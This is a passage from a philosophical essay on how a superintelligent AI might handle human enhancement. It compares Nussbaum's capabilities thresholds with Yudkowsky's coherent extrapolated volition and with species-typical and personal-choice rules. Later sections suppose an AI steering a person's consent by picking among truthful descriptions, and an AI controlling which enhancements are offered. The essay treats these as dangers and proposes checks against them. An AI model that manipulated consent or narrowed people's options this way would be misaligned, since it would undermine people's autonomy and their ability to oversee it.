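The threshold levels are more exposed to change, most obviously in the first item, which requires "a human life of normal length". On one reading, the normal length is the average. According to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy* (2023), global life expectancy at birth was 32 years in 1900 and 71 in 2021. A later series from Our World in Data gives 73 for 2023. On this reading, a woman who died at 40 in 1900 had exceeded the threshold by eight years. If an AI enabled most people to live to 170, someone who died at 100 would have died prematurely.

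Another reading takes the normal length of a life from human biology. Life expectancy at birth is a poor guide to that, because deaths in infancy pull it down. Trumble and Schneider-Crease (2020), in *Chronic diseases of aging in an evolutionary context*, report life expectancies of 21 to 37 years for people who live by hunting, gathering or small-scale planting, whose infants die about 35 times as often as those in industrialised countries. Those who survive childhood live much longer. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* puts the most common long lifespan among hunter-gatherers at 68 to 79 years, depending on the population, while the other great apes live to 50 or 58 at most in the wild. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* quotes the anthropologists Gurven and Kaplan on "a characteristic life span for our species".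 Death rates drop steeply through childhood, stay roughly level until about 40 and then climb steadily. On this reading the normal length is about 75 years, as it was in 1900, and it would stay there even if most people began living to 170.

Nussbaum's remarks in 2008 fit neither reading well. She had just heard someone on the radio speak of living beyond "our allotted threescore years and ten", and she objected that the figure comes from conventional experience, not fate. Hunter-gatherer lifespans suggest that it is a little more than convention, because adults without modern medicine commonly live to about seventy-odd. But the figure still describes how long people live under certain conditions, and it doesn't follow that anyone should have to accept it.

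The average suits her even less as a definition of "normal". Nussbaum describes a workshop in West Bengal on the many women in one district who died in pregnancy or childbirth. The main causes were anaemia, unsafe drinking water and the distance to a clinic, none of which is natural in the sense of being unchangeable. In some of the poorest countries, where life expectancy was then under 40, many people probably thought it natural to die early. They would have been right if "normal" meant the local average, but she thinks they were wrong.

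She seems to need a third reading, on which a life of normal length is as long as a society could secure for all its members. This matches her later demand for thresholds that are high but demonstrably not impossible. This reading also sets no obvious upper limit. In 1928, when Americans could expect to live 57 years, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that no population would ever average more than 64.8. New Zealand had already passed that figure, but he had no data from there. The record life expectancy has kept rising by about one year every four years, and Our World in Data gives 88 for Hong Kong in 2021. The gains reach people of all ages. A French 15-year-old could expect to live to 58 in 1816 and to 83 in 2021.

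A threshold that tracks what is possible rises sooner than one that tracks the average. If an AI could keep everyone healthy until 170, a man it left to die of old age at 90 would have died prematurely, even if it had treated no one before him. The first item could then require something far beyond the present human range, though Nussbaum never set out to require enhancement. She might resist by stressing the word "human" in the phrase. Her remarks give little support for that, because the limits she puts on prolonging life don't concern the number of years. She doesn't even ask researchers to wait until poor countries have caught up, since basic research often brings unexpected benefits.

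### Kass on the number of years

Leon Kass had set out the opposing case in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (*First Things*, 2001), named after the Jewish toast "to life". He asks how many extra years would be reasonable. Ten sounds modest, but so do five more after that. He looks for a principle that would settle the number, such as the time a person needs to finish her projects or see her great-grandchildren grown, but finds no way to choose between the candidates. He concludes that people who ask for a few more years really want never to grow old and die.

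Kass then argues that a limited life is good for the person who lives it. A professional who played 25 per cent more tennis would not enjoy it 25 per cent more. People who know that their time is short have a reason to do something serious with it, whereas Homer's immortal gods are frivolous. He suspects that we love beautiful things partly because neither they nor we will last. Only a being who can die can risk or give her life for something better than survival. Like Nussbaum, he admires Odysseus for turning down Calypso, but he goes further than she does and asks people to resist the whole campaign against ageing. He says the wish to stay young for ever is hostile to children, because they come to take our place.

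Kass makes two large exceptions, for those who love learning and for the best friendships, which might go on growing for as long as people lived. The bookkeeper who hopes to read the Persian poets falls under the first, and her marriage may fall under the second. Also, most of his argument is about life with no limit at all. Someone who expects to die at 170 still has a deadline and can still give her life for a friend.

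His question about numbers is also a problem for him. He doesn't praise the death of a child, a young adult, or anyone else who has not yet reached "the measure of man's days", so he too needs to know the measure. He takes it from the lifespan that humans have evolved to have so far. Nussbaum leaves the maximum to each person, so she needs a number only for the minimum, and hers is unclear.

Kass's objections rest on his belief that the soul longs for wholeness, wisdom or God, and that no number of extra years could satisfy that longing. He may be right, but citizens in Nussbaum's theory may reasonably disagree about that belief. A government that followed her could therefore protect people who declined longer life on these grounds, but could not impose their refusal on others.

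Goldin, who otherwise relies on Nussbaum, says in a note that he shares Kass's intuitions on this subject. He suggests that ageing and facing death gracefully might themselves be exercises of basic capabilities. People who refused an offer of longer life could still age and face death gracefully, but their deaths would then be a choice, and accepting a death one could easily avoid is different from accepting one that nobody can avoid. Something of value might be lost, though few people would give up a longer life to preserve it.

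### When most people remember more

Any ability that a test can score raises the same problem as length of life. In an invented example, a memory test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 15. A health service counts people as normal if they score no more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the cut-off is 85. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of people fall below it.

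An AI now offers a treatment that adds 60 points to the score of anyone who takes it. If a share *p* of the population accepts, the mean becomes 100 + 60*p* and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes 225 + 3,600*p*(1 − *p*). The 225 is the original variance, which is unchanged within each group, and the rest comes from the gap between those who accept and those who decline. When 60 per cent accept, the mean is 136, the variance is 1,089 and the standard deviation is 33, so the cut-off rises to 103.

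| Share enhanced | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off for "normal" | Unenhanced people below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 15 | 85 | 16% |
| 20% | 112 | 28 | 84 | 14% |
| 40% | 124 | 33 | 91 | 27% |
| 60% | 136 | 33 | 103 | 58% |
| 80% | 148 | 28 | 120 | 91% |

With 60 per cent enhanced, 58 per cent of the people who declined count as below normal, although nobody's memory has got worse. The bookkeeper, cured of her dementia and scoring 100, is three points below the cut-off. An AI that followed the species-typical rule and used this test would have to start treating her again. If adoption reached 80 per cent, it would owe some enhancement to nearly everyone who had declined it, although the rule says it does not owe them enhancement.

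In the 20 per cent row, a small number of very high scores widens the spread faster than it raises the mean, so the cut-off drops slightly. A few people with poor memories would then officially count as normal and lose their claim to treatment because other people had bought better memories.

Boorse would accept the general result, as his example of regrown limbs shows. Nussbaum does not have to, because whether a score of 100 meets her threshold depends on what other people expect of the person who has it. If using employment contracts, ballot papers and train timetables came to require a score of 150, a score of 100 would no longer be enough. But a society could decide to keep its contracts and ballot papers usable by someone with a score of 100, and then 100 would remain enough however many people were enhanced, even as the mean rose.

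Freezing the cut-off at 85 may be no kinder than letting it move. The frozen cut-off spares unenhanced people a humiliating label, which Silvers and Stein feared a standard set for everyone would impose. But it also leaves a woman who scores 90 with no claim to help when she can no longer follow what her colleagues are saying. The moving cut-off gives her both the claim and the label. Asking whether she can still take part in the life around her avoids both problems, but that question is much harder to answer than a memory test is to score.

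### Ruling out the hive mind

Even if the items hold and each society finds sensible levels, people still have to agree on them. Nussbaum offers the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of the agreement she has in mind. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote that its framers were well aware of their religious and philosophical differences. They could still agree that a human being is an end and not merely a means, and each could explain why in his or her own terms.

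Goldin wants an agreement like this to set limits on transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond their present nature. Kass had hoped to find the limits through repugnance, the horror people feel when they imagine certain practices. Goldin objects that many people once felt the same horror at interracial marriage. Nussbaum's internalist essentialism also draws on how people respond to imagined lives, but she checks those responses against what people in many cultures value, so one person's disgust is not decisive. Goldin tries out some items on Nussbaum's list to see what they would exclude, without defending every item.

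Goldin's clearest case is a hive mind, in which technology joins many brains into one system, like the Borg of *Star Trek*. Members could no longer produce works of their own choosing, so joining would destroy part of the fourth item on Nussbaum's list. It would also violate practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. Goldin concludes that people should prevent any technology that makes significant progress toward a hive mind. He welcomes drugs or surgery that restore a patient's emotional balance but rejects treatments that would make her immune to every unpleasant feeling. He thinks, more tentatively, that super-athletes created by surgery or genetic engineering might threaten sport and with it the capability for play. He finds no objection to artificial limbs, or to brain implants that help people who have lost their speech after a stroke.

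These verdicts are plausible, but the one on hive minds is too sweeping for a theory about opportunities. Nussbaum says it is wrong in politics to look down on people who choose to live in the military or in an authoritarian religious community, where others make most of their decisions. Someone who joined a hive for a month, and could leave whenever she liked, would resemble a novice in a strict convent. She would stop exercising her practical reason for a while but keep the capability. Hives that nobody can leave, or in which members lose the ability to want to leave, would take away the capability itself, and the list gives a strong reason to prevent them.

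### What could hold the agreement in place

Goldin raises a difficulty for his own proposal. Nussbaum's evidence comes from what people value now and have valued in the past, and people in the future may value other things. Nearly everyone today regards choosing for oneself as fundamental to human life. But Goldin can imagine a long series of small changes to the brain, each adding a little more AI, that ends with people living as parts of a collective. The consensus about what makes a life human may change along the way. He cites a 2024 interview in which Elon Musk described a symbiosis of humans and AI as the ultimate goal of Neuralink. The people at the end of the series may well consider themselves human, and Goldin asks why our way of deciding who counts as one of us should take priority over theirs. On what would prevent the list from changing radically, he writes, "I am afraid that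 I have no answer." He hopes that public deliberation will slow down those who are in a hurry.

Nussbaum added political rights to her list because she found better arguments, and future citizens may find better ones still. Such changes of mind are not a threat. Goldin describes a different kind of change, because the treatments would alter the people who weigh the arguments. Nussbaum already refuses to take satisfaction at face value when deprived people have learned to want little, and she could treat a contented collective in the same way. But the collective could make the same objection to us, saying that we value our privacy and mortality only because we have never been able to escape them.

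One answer is to fix the standard to a historical group, such as the people alive in 2026. Later agreements would not count, and "normal" memory would always mean 85 or more on the test. This is clear and easy to apply, but any date is arbitrary, and history gives little reason to trust any particular one. A standard fixed in 1900 would have made 32 a normal length of life and left most of the world's women without a vote. Fixing the standard also conflicts with Nussbaum's insistence that the list stay open to revision.

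A weaker version is more attractive. The levels of 2026 could serve as a minimum that later generations may raise but not lower. In the illustration, the cut-off would then stay at 85 when a fifth of the population enhanced themselves, and the people with poor memories would keep their claim. Applied to the items on the list, the same rule would allow additions and forbid deletions. Nussbaum permits deletions, and the rule would have prevented her from removing separateness, which was on her 1992 list and is the item Goldin most needs against the hive.

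Giving each population its own list would avoid having to choose whose agreement counts. Nussbaum's treatment of other species suggests the idea, and it may be right for a group that had lived apart for centuries. Within a single society it would work badly. If the enhanced people in the illustration had their own norm, their cut-off would be 145. An enhanced man whose score fell to 130 would have a claim on the health service, while an unenhanced woman who scored 90 would have none, even though he would still remember far more than she ever had. Officials would also have to decide which list applied to the children of mixed marriages. A hive might demand its own list too, one that left out practical reason. Nussbaum thinks that individuals have claims and species do not, so she would first ask whether the hive still contained any individuals.

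The remaining possibility is to restate the list without reference to a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a biological use of "human", for members of *Homo sapiens*, from a moral use, for persons or members of the moral community. In the 2008 version the word appears in five of the ten items, and in four of them the moral use is enough. "Truly human" thinking is thinking informed by education. To work "as a human being" is to use one's practical reason among colleagues who recognise one another. Concern for "other human beings" could become concern for other persons, and "human association" could become "association". Only "a human life of normal length" seems to need the biological use, and even that could become a life as long as a society can secure for everyone.

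Stated like this, the list would easily apply to the altered girl, the uploaded mind and the bookkeeper, but it would no longer help set the levels. Nussbaum argues that every child should learn language because the child will live among human beings. Her argument must also depend on what kind of creature the child is, because dogs live among human beings too, and nobody owes them language or a vote. This might be less of a problem for enhanced people than for dogs, since most enhanced people would be able to say what they needed.

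None of these proposals would prevent the shift that worries Goldin, because later generations could abandon a fixed date or a careful wording. People living now can still affect how the shift happens. They can insist on reversible treatments, so that those who have changed their minds can be asked again after changing back, and they can make sure that some people remain unenhanced and keep an equal vote. An overlapping consensus is impressive because the people who reach it disagree about so much else. If one AI had adjusted everybody's brain, unanimous support for a new list would not be impressive, because the agreement would have a single source.

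## What a superintelligence should provide: three rules compared, 2004 to 2026

Daniels, Habermas and Sandberg wrote about doctors, insurers, parents and companies, all of them short of money or knowledge. A superintelligence that could adjust everybody's brain would be a different kind of supplier, so some of the older arguments would lose their force and others would matter more.

### What the older debate took for granted

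The older writers expected enhancement to be expensive. If an AI could triple someone's memory for the price of a vaccination, insurers and Daniels could no longer object to the cost and would need a different reason to refuse the bookkeeper. But even cheap enhancement would affect who got things that stayed scarce, such as a country's highest office, lakefront land, and the free evenings of the bookkeeper's husband.

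The older writers also assumed that the first patients would be taking a risk. The parts of a human brain evolved to work together as they are, so enlarging one region or raising the level of one chemical may upset the rest. A superintelligence could probably predict most of the physical effects, but predicting how someone's life would go is harder, because the AI would need a model of her mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the worry that a model detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person. If so, an AI that tested the tripled memory on a simulated bookkeeper would be experimenting on someone who had not agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought that avoiding such simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict any one individual, in which case the bookkeeper might have to find out for herself how the extra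 memory affected her marriage.

The third assumption concerned influence. Consent protects patients partly because doctors have limited power over them. A surgeon knows more about the operation than the bookkeeper does, but the bookkeeper knows more about herself and can ask another surgeon. A superintelligence might know which words would persuade her, and any other adviser might run on the same system. Ratti and Graves point out that AI tools already affect what people think they can achieve, by making some possibilities visible and obscuring others.

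### Asking what people would want

In his essay, Yudkowsky proposes the aim people should give a superintelligence if they ever learn how to give it one reliably. He mentions enhancement only in passing, but his proposal would determine what the AI did about it.

Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the diamond was there. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is, roughly, what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also allows for what they would learn by growing up together, and it counts only the wishes on which they agree.

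An AI can extrapolate a person's wishes a short or a long way. Suppose the bookkeeper wants her memory tripled because she thinks clients leave when she forgets things, but the AI knows they leave because she never returns their calls. She would see the point as soon as someone told her, so the distance is short. If the AI predicted that after centuries of growth she would want to dissolve into a larger mind, she might not understand that wish now, and the distance would be long.

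Yudkowsky wanted the wishes of people's far-future selves to count more as warnings than as instructions. If those selves probably attached huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake that exists. An AI following this principle could warn the bookkeeper against a change she would regret, but could not push her towards a capacity whose value she cannot see. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to build the principle in from the start or let people adopt it later.

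He was much surer that nobody should give an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that pursued ten of them perfectly would override the others, for example by keeping everyone safe but taking away their freedom. He wrote that if he set down ten rights himself, he "would get at least three Wrong".

Nussbaum could accept much of this, since she never meant her ten-item list to be complete and the governments she addresses have many other laws and purposes. The danger arises if the list becomes the AI's entire goal. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) uses the capability approach to separate two projects. One judges an AI's tasks and goals by commitments that people hold independently of it, as the United Nations did when it asked whether AI served its development goals. The other builds ethical commitments into the system's data, training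 and design. Nussbaum's list suits the first project well. But an AI with only the list built into it would have no reason to respect, for instance, separateness, which she had removed from the list.

Yudkowsky also explained why he would not have the AI simply grant each person's own extrapolated wishes. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might have no wish for rescue as other people understand it, even if the AI extrapolated carefully from her present mind, and an infant's mind contains no plan to become an adult. He therefore wanted to begin with the wishes of humanity as a whole, which could later decide to leave everything to individuals. He thought that moving from individual wishes to collective ones would be impossible. He imagined that people might require certain minds to mature before making such choices, as a six-year-old must grow to eighteen before deciding where to go next.

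The bookkeeper's case is a serious problem for the personal-choice rule. If her dementia were far advanced, an AI that acted only on her choices might have no mandate to cure her. Somebody has to decide that she should regain the ability to choose, and Nussbaum's list justifies that decision because it includes practical reason.

Extrapolation has its own difficulty. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a modern computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game eventually dies out. Learning more gave people like the scientist new wishes as well as better ways to satisfy old ones. So what the bookkeeper would want if she knew more depends partly on what the AI imagines teaching her.

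Yudkowsky worried that an extrapolated majority might be selfish. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and stop the AI before it acted, though he wasn't sure one would be necessary. He ruled out letting anyone steer the result, because he regarded that as taking over the world.

### Growing up slowly among greater minds

In a later series of essays on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky asked what would keep life worth living once nobody was ill or poor. He called the subject fun theory. According to the forum's entry *Fun Theory*, one aim of fun theory is to prevent extreme boredom in people whose enhanced minds have exhausted every challenge.

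Yudkowsky's summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), is advice to novelists and futurists, and much of it concerns pace. People should become more intelligent fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot absorb their new intelligence. To improve a life, people should try changing the surroundings before the mind, and should prefer small mental changes to large ones. This resembles the stepwise approach that Blackford recommended to Agar, but puts the environment first. For Nussbaum's daughter, it would mean stopping the mockery before correcting her clumsiness.

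Yudkowsky also argues that extra options can do harm even when people are free to decline them. He thinks a shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who doesn't take the shortcut. A mountaineer who could ask an AI to put her on the summit may find the climb a little absurd. A permanent offer of something extremely tempting and dangerous is worse, because people must resist it every day of their lives. He suggests putting difficult locks on such options, so that anyone who can open one is likely to understand the danger.

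*Amputation of Destiny*, another essay in the series, discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its human citizens are healthy and wealthy and live about four hundred years, while vastly more intelligent machines called Minds run everything. Yudkowsky thinks the citizens are no longer the main characters in their own story. They can ask a Mind for whatever they want, and a Mind could do any of their useful work better. He suspects that their short lives are linked to their never growing more intelligent. He would like existing people to grow, at a pace that suits them, and then decide for themselves what kinds of greater minds should exist. Until then, he would keep any superintelligence from competing with them and, if possible, build it without feelings or ambitions of its own.

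One reader replied that some people would want to grow as fast as possible. If the AI let them, the first to become a Mind would overshadow everybody else just as an artificial Mind would. If it held them back because others were not ready, it would restrict one person's intelligence for other people's comfort. Yudkowsky's essay does not solve this problem, which any rule that makes enhancement available gradually also faces.

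### What remains worth doing, and who opts out

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines that humanity has solved the problems of safety and government and has reached the limits of technology. *David Udell's Shortform* summarises the premise as one in which machines outperform people even at the work that leisure involves. Nobody would need to study to gain wisdom if an AI could painlessly put it into their heads. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, in contrast to shallow redundancy, in which people only lose their jobs. He also assumes that people could alter their own minds at will, so a bored person could remove her boredom.

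He thinks life would still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities that people value for themselves, and purposes that arise from rules they adopt or from their ties to others. If the bookkeeper's purpose is to know Persian, the AI serves her best by installing it. If she wants to learn it, or has promised a friend that she will, the AI cannot do that for her. People would still have the opportunity to use their minds, the fourth item on Nussbaum's list, even if better minds existed. But the right to seek work on equal terms, which is part of her tenth item, would be worth little if no employer needed anybody.

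In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much nearer changes. He argues that AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten, and that the human lifespan might double to about 150. He uses the phrase "biological freedom" for people's control over things like their weight, appearance and reproduction, and says that everyone should be able to choose what they want to become, which comes close to the personal-choice rule. He also fears that people who turn down AI's benefits could fall further behind. He rejects coercion and hopes that better public understanding of science will help, but he still treats their refusal as a problem to overcome, much as the health official in Sandberg's example did.

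In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also warns that efforts to make people more intelligent might make them unstable or hungry for power. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that many people would probably go on living much as before, while some would choose to "plug in" to computers. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier suggested a more complete merger in *The Singularity*, where people could join a world of far more intelligent machines by gradually uploading their minds and only then enhancing them. None of these remarks is a policy for deciding what an AI should offer.

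Researchers who apply ideas of flourishing to AI have mostly addressed other questions. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm, as psychologists once concentrated on mental illness, and should also build systems that help people flourish. By flourishing they mean such things as health, purpose, character and close relationships. They are not writing about altering bodies or brains, but their warning about paternalism also applies to enhancement. They contrast consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help her towards her own larger goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals.

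Ratti and Graves use Nussbaum's list to audit medical AI, and enhancement is not their subject either. But they make good use of what capability theorists call conversion factors, the conditions that let a person turn a resource into a real opportunity. A bicycle is much more useful in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in a desert. The usefulness of a faster mind or an extra sense also depends on such conditions.

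### A life of three hundred years

The three rules differ on what the AI should do when people ask for a lifespan of 300 years, thought at ten times the usual speed, a new sense, or the merging of two minds into one. The table uses the weaker version of the species-typical rule, which treats the species norm as a minimum. If the norm were also a maximum, the rule would forbid granting any of the four requests.

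| Request | Species-typical rule | Extended-offer rule | Personal-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifespan of 300 years | Cures disease and owes no further years | Brings the treatment to everyone who wants it | Supplies it to people who ask |
| Tenfold thinking speed | Restores ordinary speed after a stroke | Offers speed if the AI judges it worth having, with surroundings to match | Lets each person decide, and find company |
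| A new sense | Owes nothing, since humans have no typical level | Lets the AI select which senses to develop | Builds the sense a person describes |
| Merging two minds | Owes nothing | Requires the AI to judge whether merging is a benefit at all | Requires both people to agree |

The first request is awkward for the ceiling because, to keep lives within the human range, the AI would eventually have to let somebody die of a condition it could reverse. Boorse did not count typical decline in old age as a disease, so an AI that followed him would cure a ninety-year-old's cancer but leave her ageing alone. She would still eventually die as her heart and arteries aged.

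A longer life benefits almost everyone who wants one, and the extended-offer rule reaches more of these people than the personal-choice rule because some would never think to ask. Those who may lose include young people waiting for positions that their elders never leave. Under any rule, someone who accepts a longer life but loves a person who declines it will probably spend two centuries without them.

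Length of life differs from the other cases because a woman who takes the treatment can later stop and let herself age, while one who declines it and dies at 85 cannot change her mind. Caution about irreversible change usually favours leaving things as they are, but here it favours offering the treatment early. Life stays on Nussbaum's list, though her remarks on premature death suggest that its threshold would rise once the AI could secure 300 years for all.

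### Ten times as fast

If the bookkeeper's thoughts ran ten times faster, a two-second pause before her husband answered would feel like twenty. She would do ten years of thinking in one calendar year, while her hands and voice moved at their old speed. She would benefit greatly in work she can do in her head, but without companions or tools that could keep up with her, the main result might be loneliness. Speeding up every part of her brain equally might disturb it less than enlarging one part. But brains also learn by connecting events that happen close together, and events in the outside world would seem ten times further apart to her.

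This leaves out the people who have to deal with her. In a negotiation, she would have an hour of thought for every six minutes her opponent had. Much of the advantage depends on being faster than others, and they would be under strong pressure to follow. A switch could return her to ordinary speed, but after five calendar years at full speed she would still have fifty years of thought behind her, and her husband would have five.

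Her capability for thought increases, but affiliation could shrink for both of them. Her capabilities under the tenth item on Nussbaum's list survive only if parliaments and courts keep working at a pace that her slower fellow citizens can follow. Under the species-typical rule, none of this arises because nobody is sped up. Under the extended-offer rule, the AI would provide suitable companions and surroundings as well as speed, while under the personal-choice rule she would have to find the companions and surroundings herself.

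### A new sense

A sense of magnetic north would let the bookkeeper feel which way she was facing, and few enhancements do others so little harm. Strangely, a ceiling would forbid her to have a compass in her body while allowing her to carry one in her pocket. The floor doesn't help her either, because there is no human standard for this sense that she could fall short of. The same is true of Sandberg's example of a magnet in a fingertip.

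A sense that detected fear or deceit in other people would benefit those who had it, but everybody around them would lose some privacy without having chosen to. Under the extended-offer rule, the AI would be responsible for weighing these effects before it developed the sense. If the personal-choice rule required only the recipient's consent, it would not account for other people's loss of privacy.

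Surgeons could remove the organ, but its effects might outlast it. Someone who had grown up with an extra sense would have learned to know people and places through it, and losing it might feel like going blind. Nussbaum's heading about senses, imagination and thought needs no change. But if builders began to mark exits with magnetic signals, people without the extra sense would acquire a disability. Builders could fix this cheaply by using printed signs as well.

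### Two minds into one

Suppose the bookkeeper and her husband ask the AI to join them into one mind with both sets of memories. It isn't clear that anyone gains. If the result is a new person, both of them have ceased to exist, and Aristotle's question of whether one should wish a friend to become a god applies to each. If the two somehow continue in it, neither can disagree with the other or decide to leave.

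Their children and friends would lose two people and gain a stranger. Officials would have to decide whether the merged person had one vote or two. Dividing the mind later would not restore the couple, because both halves would have memories formed after the merger, and neither would be either of the original people. Of the four requests, this one would be the hardest to undo.

Under Nussbaum's list, a merger that ends either partner's ability to decide is objectionable for the same reasons as a hive that nobody can leave. A link that lets the couple share thoughts, and that either can switch off, is much easier to defend. They might treat it as an unusually intimate form of conversation.

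If a person merged with the AI itself, the two minds would also differ greatly in size. If the AI did 99 per cent of the thinking, the combined mind might have the bookkeeper's memories but very little of her judgment. Under the extended-offer rule, the AI would be offering people a merger with itself, which would make it especially unsuited to judge whether the offer was good for them.

### The ceiling and the more powerful being

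The objection to a ceiling is that it would let a more powerful being decide how far human beings may develop. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. A person can usually escape a meddling relative or government, if only by leaving, but could not escape an AI that controlled every enhancement technology.

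A ceiling is easier to defend if people choose it themselves. Citizens could ask the AI to refuse certain enhancements because they would harm others, just as they now ask officials to enforce pollution rules. The ceiling would then be a law they could repeal. But its justification would be the harm to others, which differs between the magnetic sense and the tenfold speed, although both are outside the human range. That justification therefore doesn't support setting the ceiling at the limits of the human range.

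A permanent ceiling on human abilities could also undermine the independence that some of its supporters want to protect. The AI would have no such limit, so people held at their present abilities would have to rely forever on a mind whose work they could not check. Yudkowsky hoped instead that people would eventually know and understand enough to vote directly on matters the AI had first handled for them.

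### Who writes the menu

The paternalism is less obvious under the extended-offer rule, since everyone may refuse. But the AI decides which capacities to develop, and people can choose only among those. Suppose it could develop a thousand capacities and offers twenty. If its designers had taught it to value what tests can measure, the twenty might include memory and reaction time but nothing that made people better at comforting one another. People would not notice the omission, because they would not know what the other 980 were.

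People could reduce this power by asking for capacities the AI had not offered, and by requiring it to publish which ones it had rejected and why. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of oversight to one. For enhancement, that could mean a monastery, a trade union and a university each commissioning its own selection of capacities. This would help only if the selections came from systems that were independent of one another.

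Without a menu, people cannot ask for a capacity they have never heard of, and those with more education would probably ask for more. The extended-offer rule does better here because it requires the AI to make sure that opportunities reach people who would not have found them alone.

### A choice the AI can predict

The personal-choice rule relies on the choice being the person's own. Suppose the AI has a hundred truthful ways to describe the tripled memory, and can predict that the bookkeeper would accept after hearing any one of 30 descriptions and decline after hearing any one of the other 70. The AI then determines her answer by picking the description, even though it tells no lie, applies no pressure, and leaves her to think the matter over and decide.

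Picking a description at random would stop the AI from steering her, but would leave her decision to chance. Yudkowsky's idea of spread is more useful. He used the term for wishes that could turn out in several ways, and wanted the AI to leave options open in such cases. The AI could make an irreversible change only if the bookkeeper would accept it after nearly all the truthful descriptions, so it would proceed at 95 out of 100 but wait at 30. A refusal would need no such test, since she could ask again next year. Refusing longer life is the exception, because someone who is dying may not be able to ask again.

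Only the AI can count the answers it predicts, which is a weakness of this test. Waiting is a partial check, because a wish that lasts through a year of ordinary conversation with other people depends less on one clever description. Her husband, a doctor or an AI built by a rival organisation could also question her without the first AI present. If the AI had spent years influencing everyone she might consult, these safeguards would fail, and so would any rule that depends on consent, including the right to refuse under the extended-offer rule.

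### A floor with staged options above it

The rules can serve different purposes. Nussbaum's thresholds could be the minimum that the AI guarantees to everyone, including people who refuse all enhancement. Beyond that minimum, each person could choose. Easily reversible options would come first, and others only after people had lived with the earlier ones. The AI would also have duties towards those who decline.

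The AI would first treat the bookkeeper's dementia, because the floor includes the capacity to plan her own life. It would ask whether she wanted more only after that, so she would answer with the judgment the treatment had restored. Children would receive whatever the floor requires, and anything more would wait until they were adults.

The AI would grant the four requests at different times. Longer life would be available early, because people can stop the treatment but cannot reverse a death. A magnetic sense could follow as soon as it was safe. Tenfold speed would need more preparation, such as rules that hearings and negotiations run at ordinary speed if any party asks. Couples could try a link with an off switch, but full merger would stay locked for a long time because the AI could not undo it, whether or not it fell within the human range.

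Staging does not solve the problem that Yudkowsky's reader raised. Suppose one woman raises her abilities by 10 per cent a year and her neighbour raises his by 3 per cent. Each yearly step is small, and both are free to stop. After fifty years her abilities are about 117 times what they were and his about 4.4 times, so if they started level, she is nearly 27 times as able as he is. Slowing everyone to the neighbour's pace would in effect be a ceiling. Limiting the power that greater ability brings would probably be better. She would have one vote, like him, and the same rules about weapons, monopolies and public office would apply to her. Such limits may be hard to enforce against a very able person, though a superintelligence should find it easier than a human police force would.

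People who decline enhancement need the legal right to refuse, tax forms they can use, decent work, and an AI that stops asking. If Yudkowsky is right about tempting offers, they should be able to have the offer withdrawn until they raise the subject themselves.

A treatment that leaves people perfectly contented may be easy to reverse and still never be reversed, because nobody who has taken it wants to go back. One precaution is to make the first use temporary. The bookkeeper could have the extra memory for six months, return to her old one, and then decide. The test would be imperfect, because she would have to rely on a diary and her husband for much of what the six months had been like, but she would make the final decision with her ordinary memory. Agar could accept such a trial, although he would still doubt that ordinary people should want radical enhancements.

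Someone must also decide when each option becomes available. If the AI alone classified changes as reversible or safe, it would regain the control over people's options that made the extended-offer rule worrying. Elected bodies could decide in public, with the AI's advice, and include both members who had accepted enhancement and members who had refused it.

Yudkowsky's argument about one-way moves supports starting cautiously, and he advised humanity to "take it sloooow". A society can lift a temporary limit on enhancement later, but it may never be able to impose one after a few people have become vastly more powerful. This is the best argument for the species-typical rule as a starting point with a date for review.

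Delaying some requests would do more harm than delaying others. At Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a year's wait would mean about 55 million deaths. The species-typical rule would prevent many of these, because the AI would already be curing disease, but deaths from ageing itself would continue. Nobody dies from lacking a magnetic sense or a merged mind, so the argument for waiting is far stronger for those requests.
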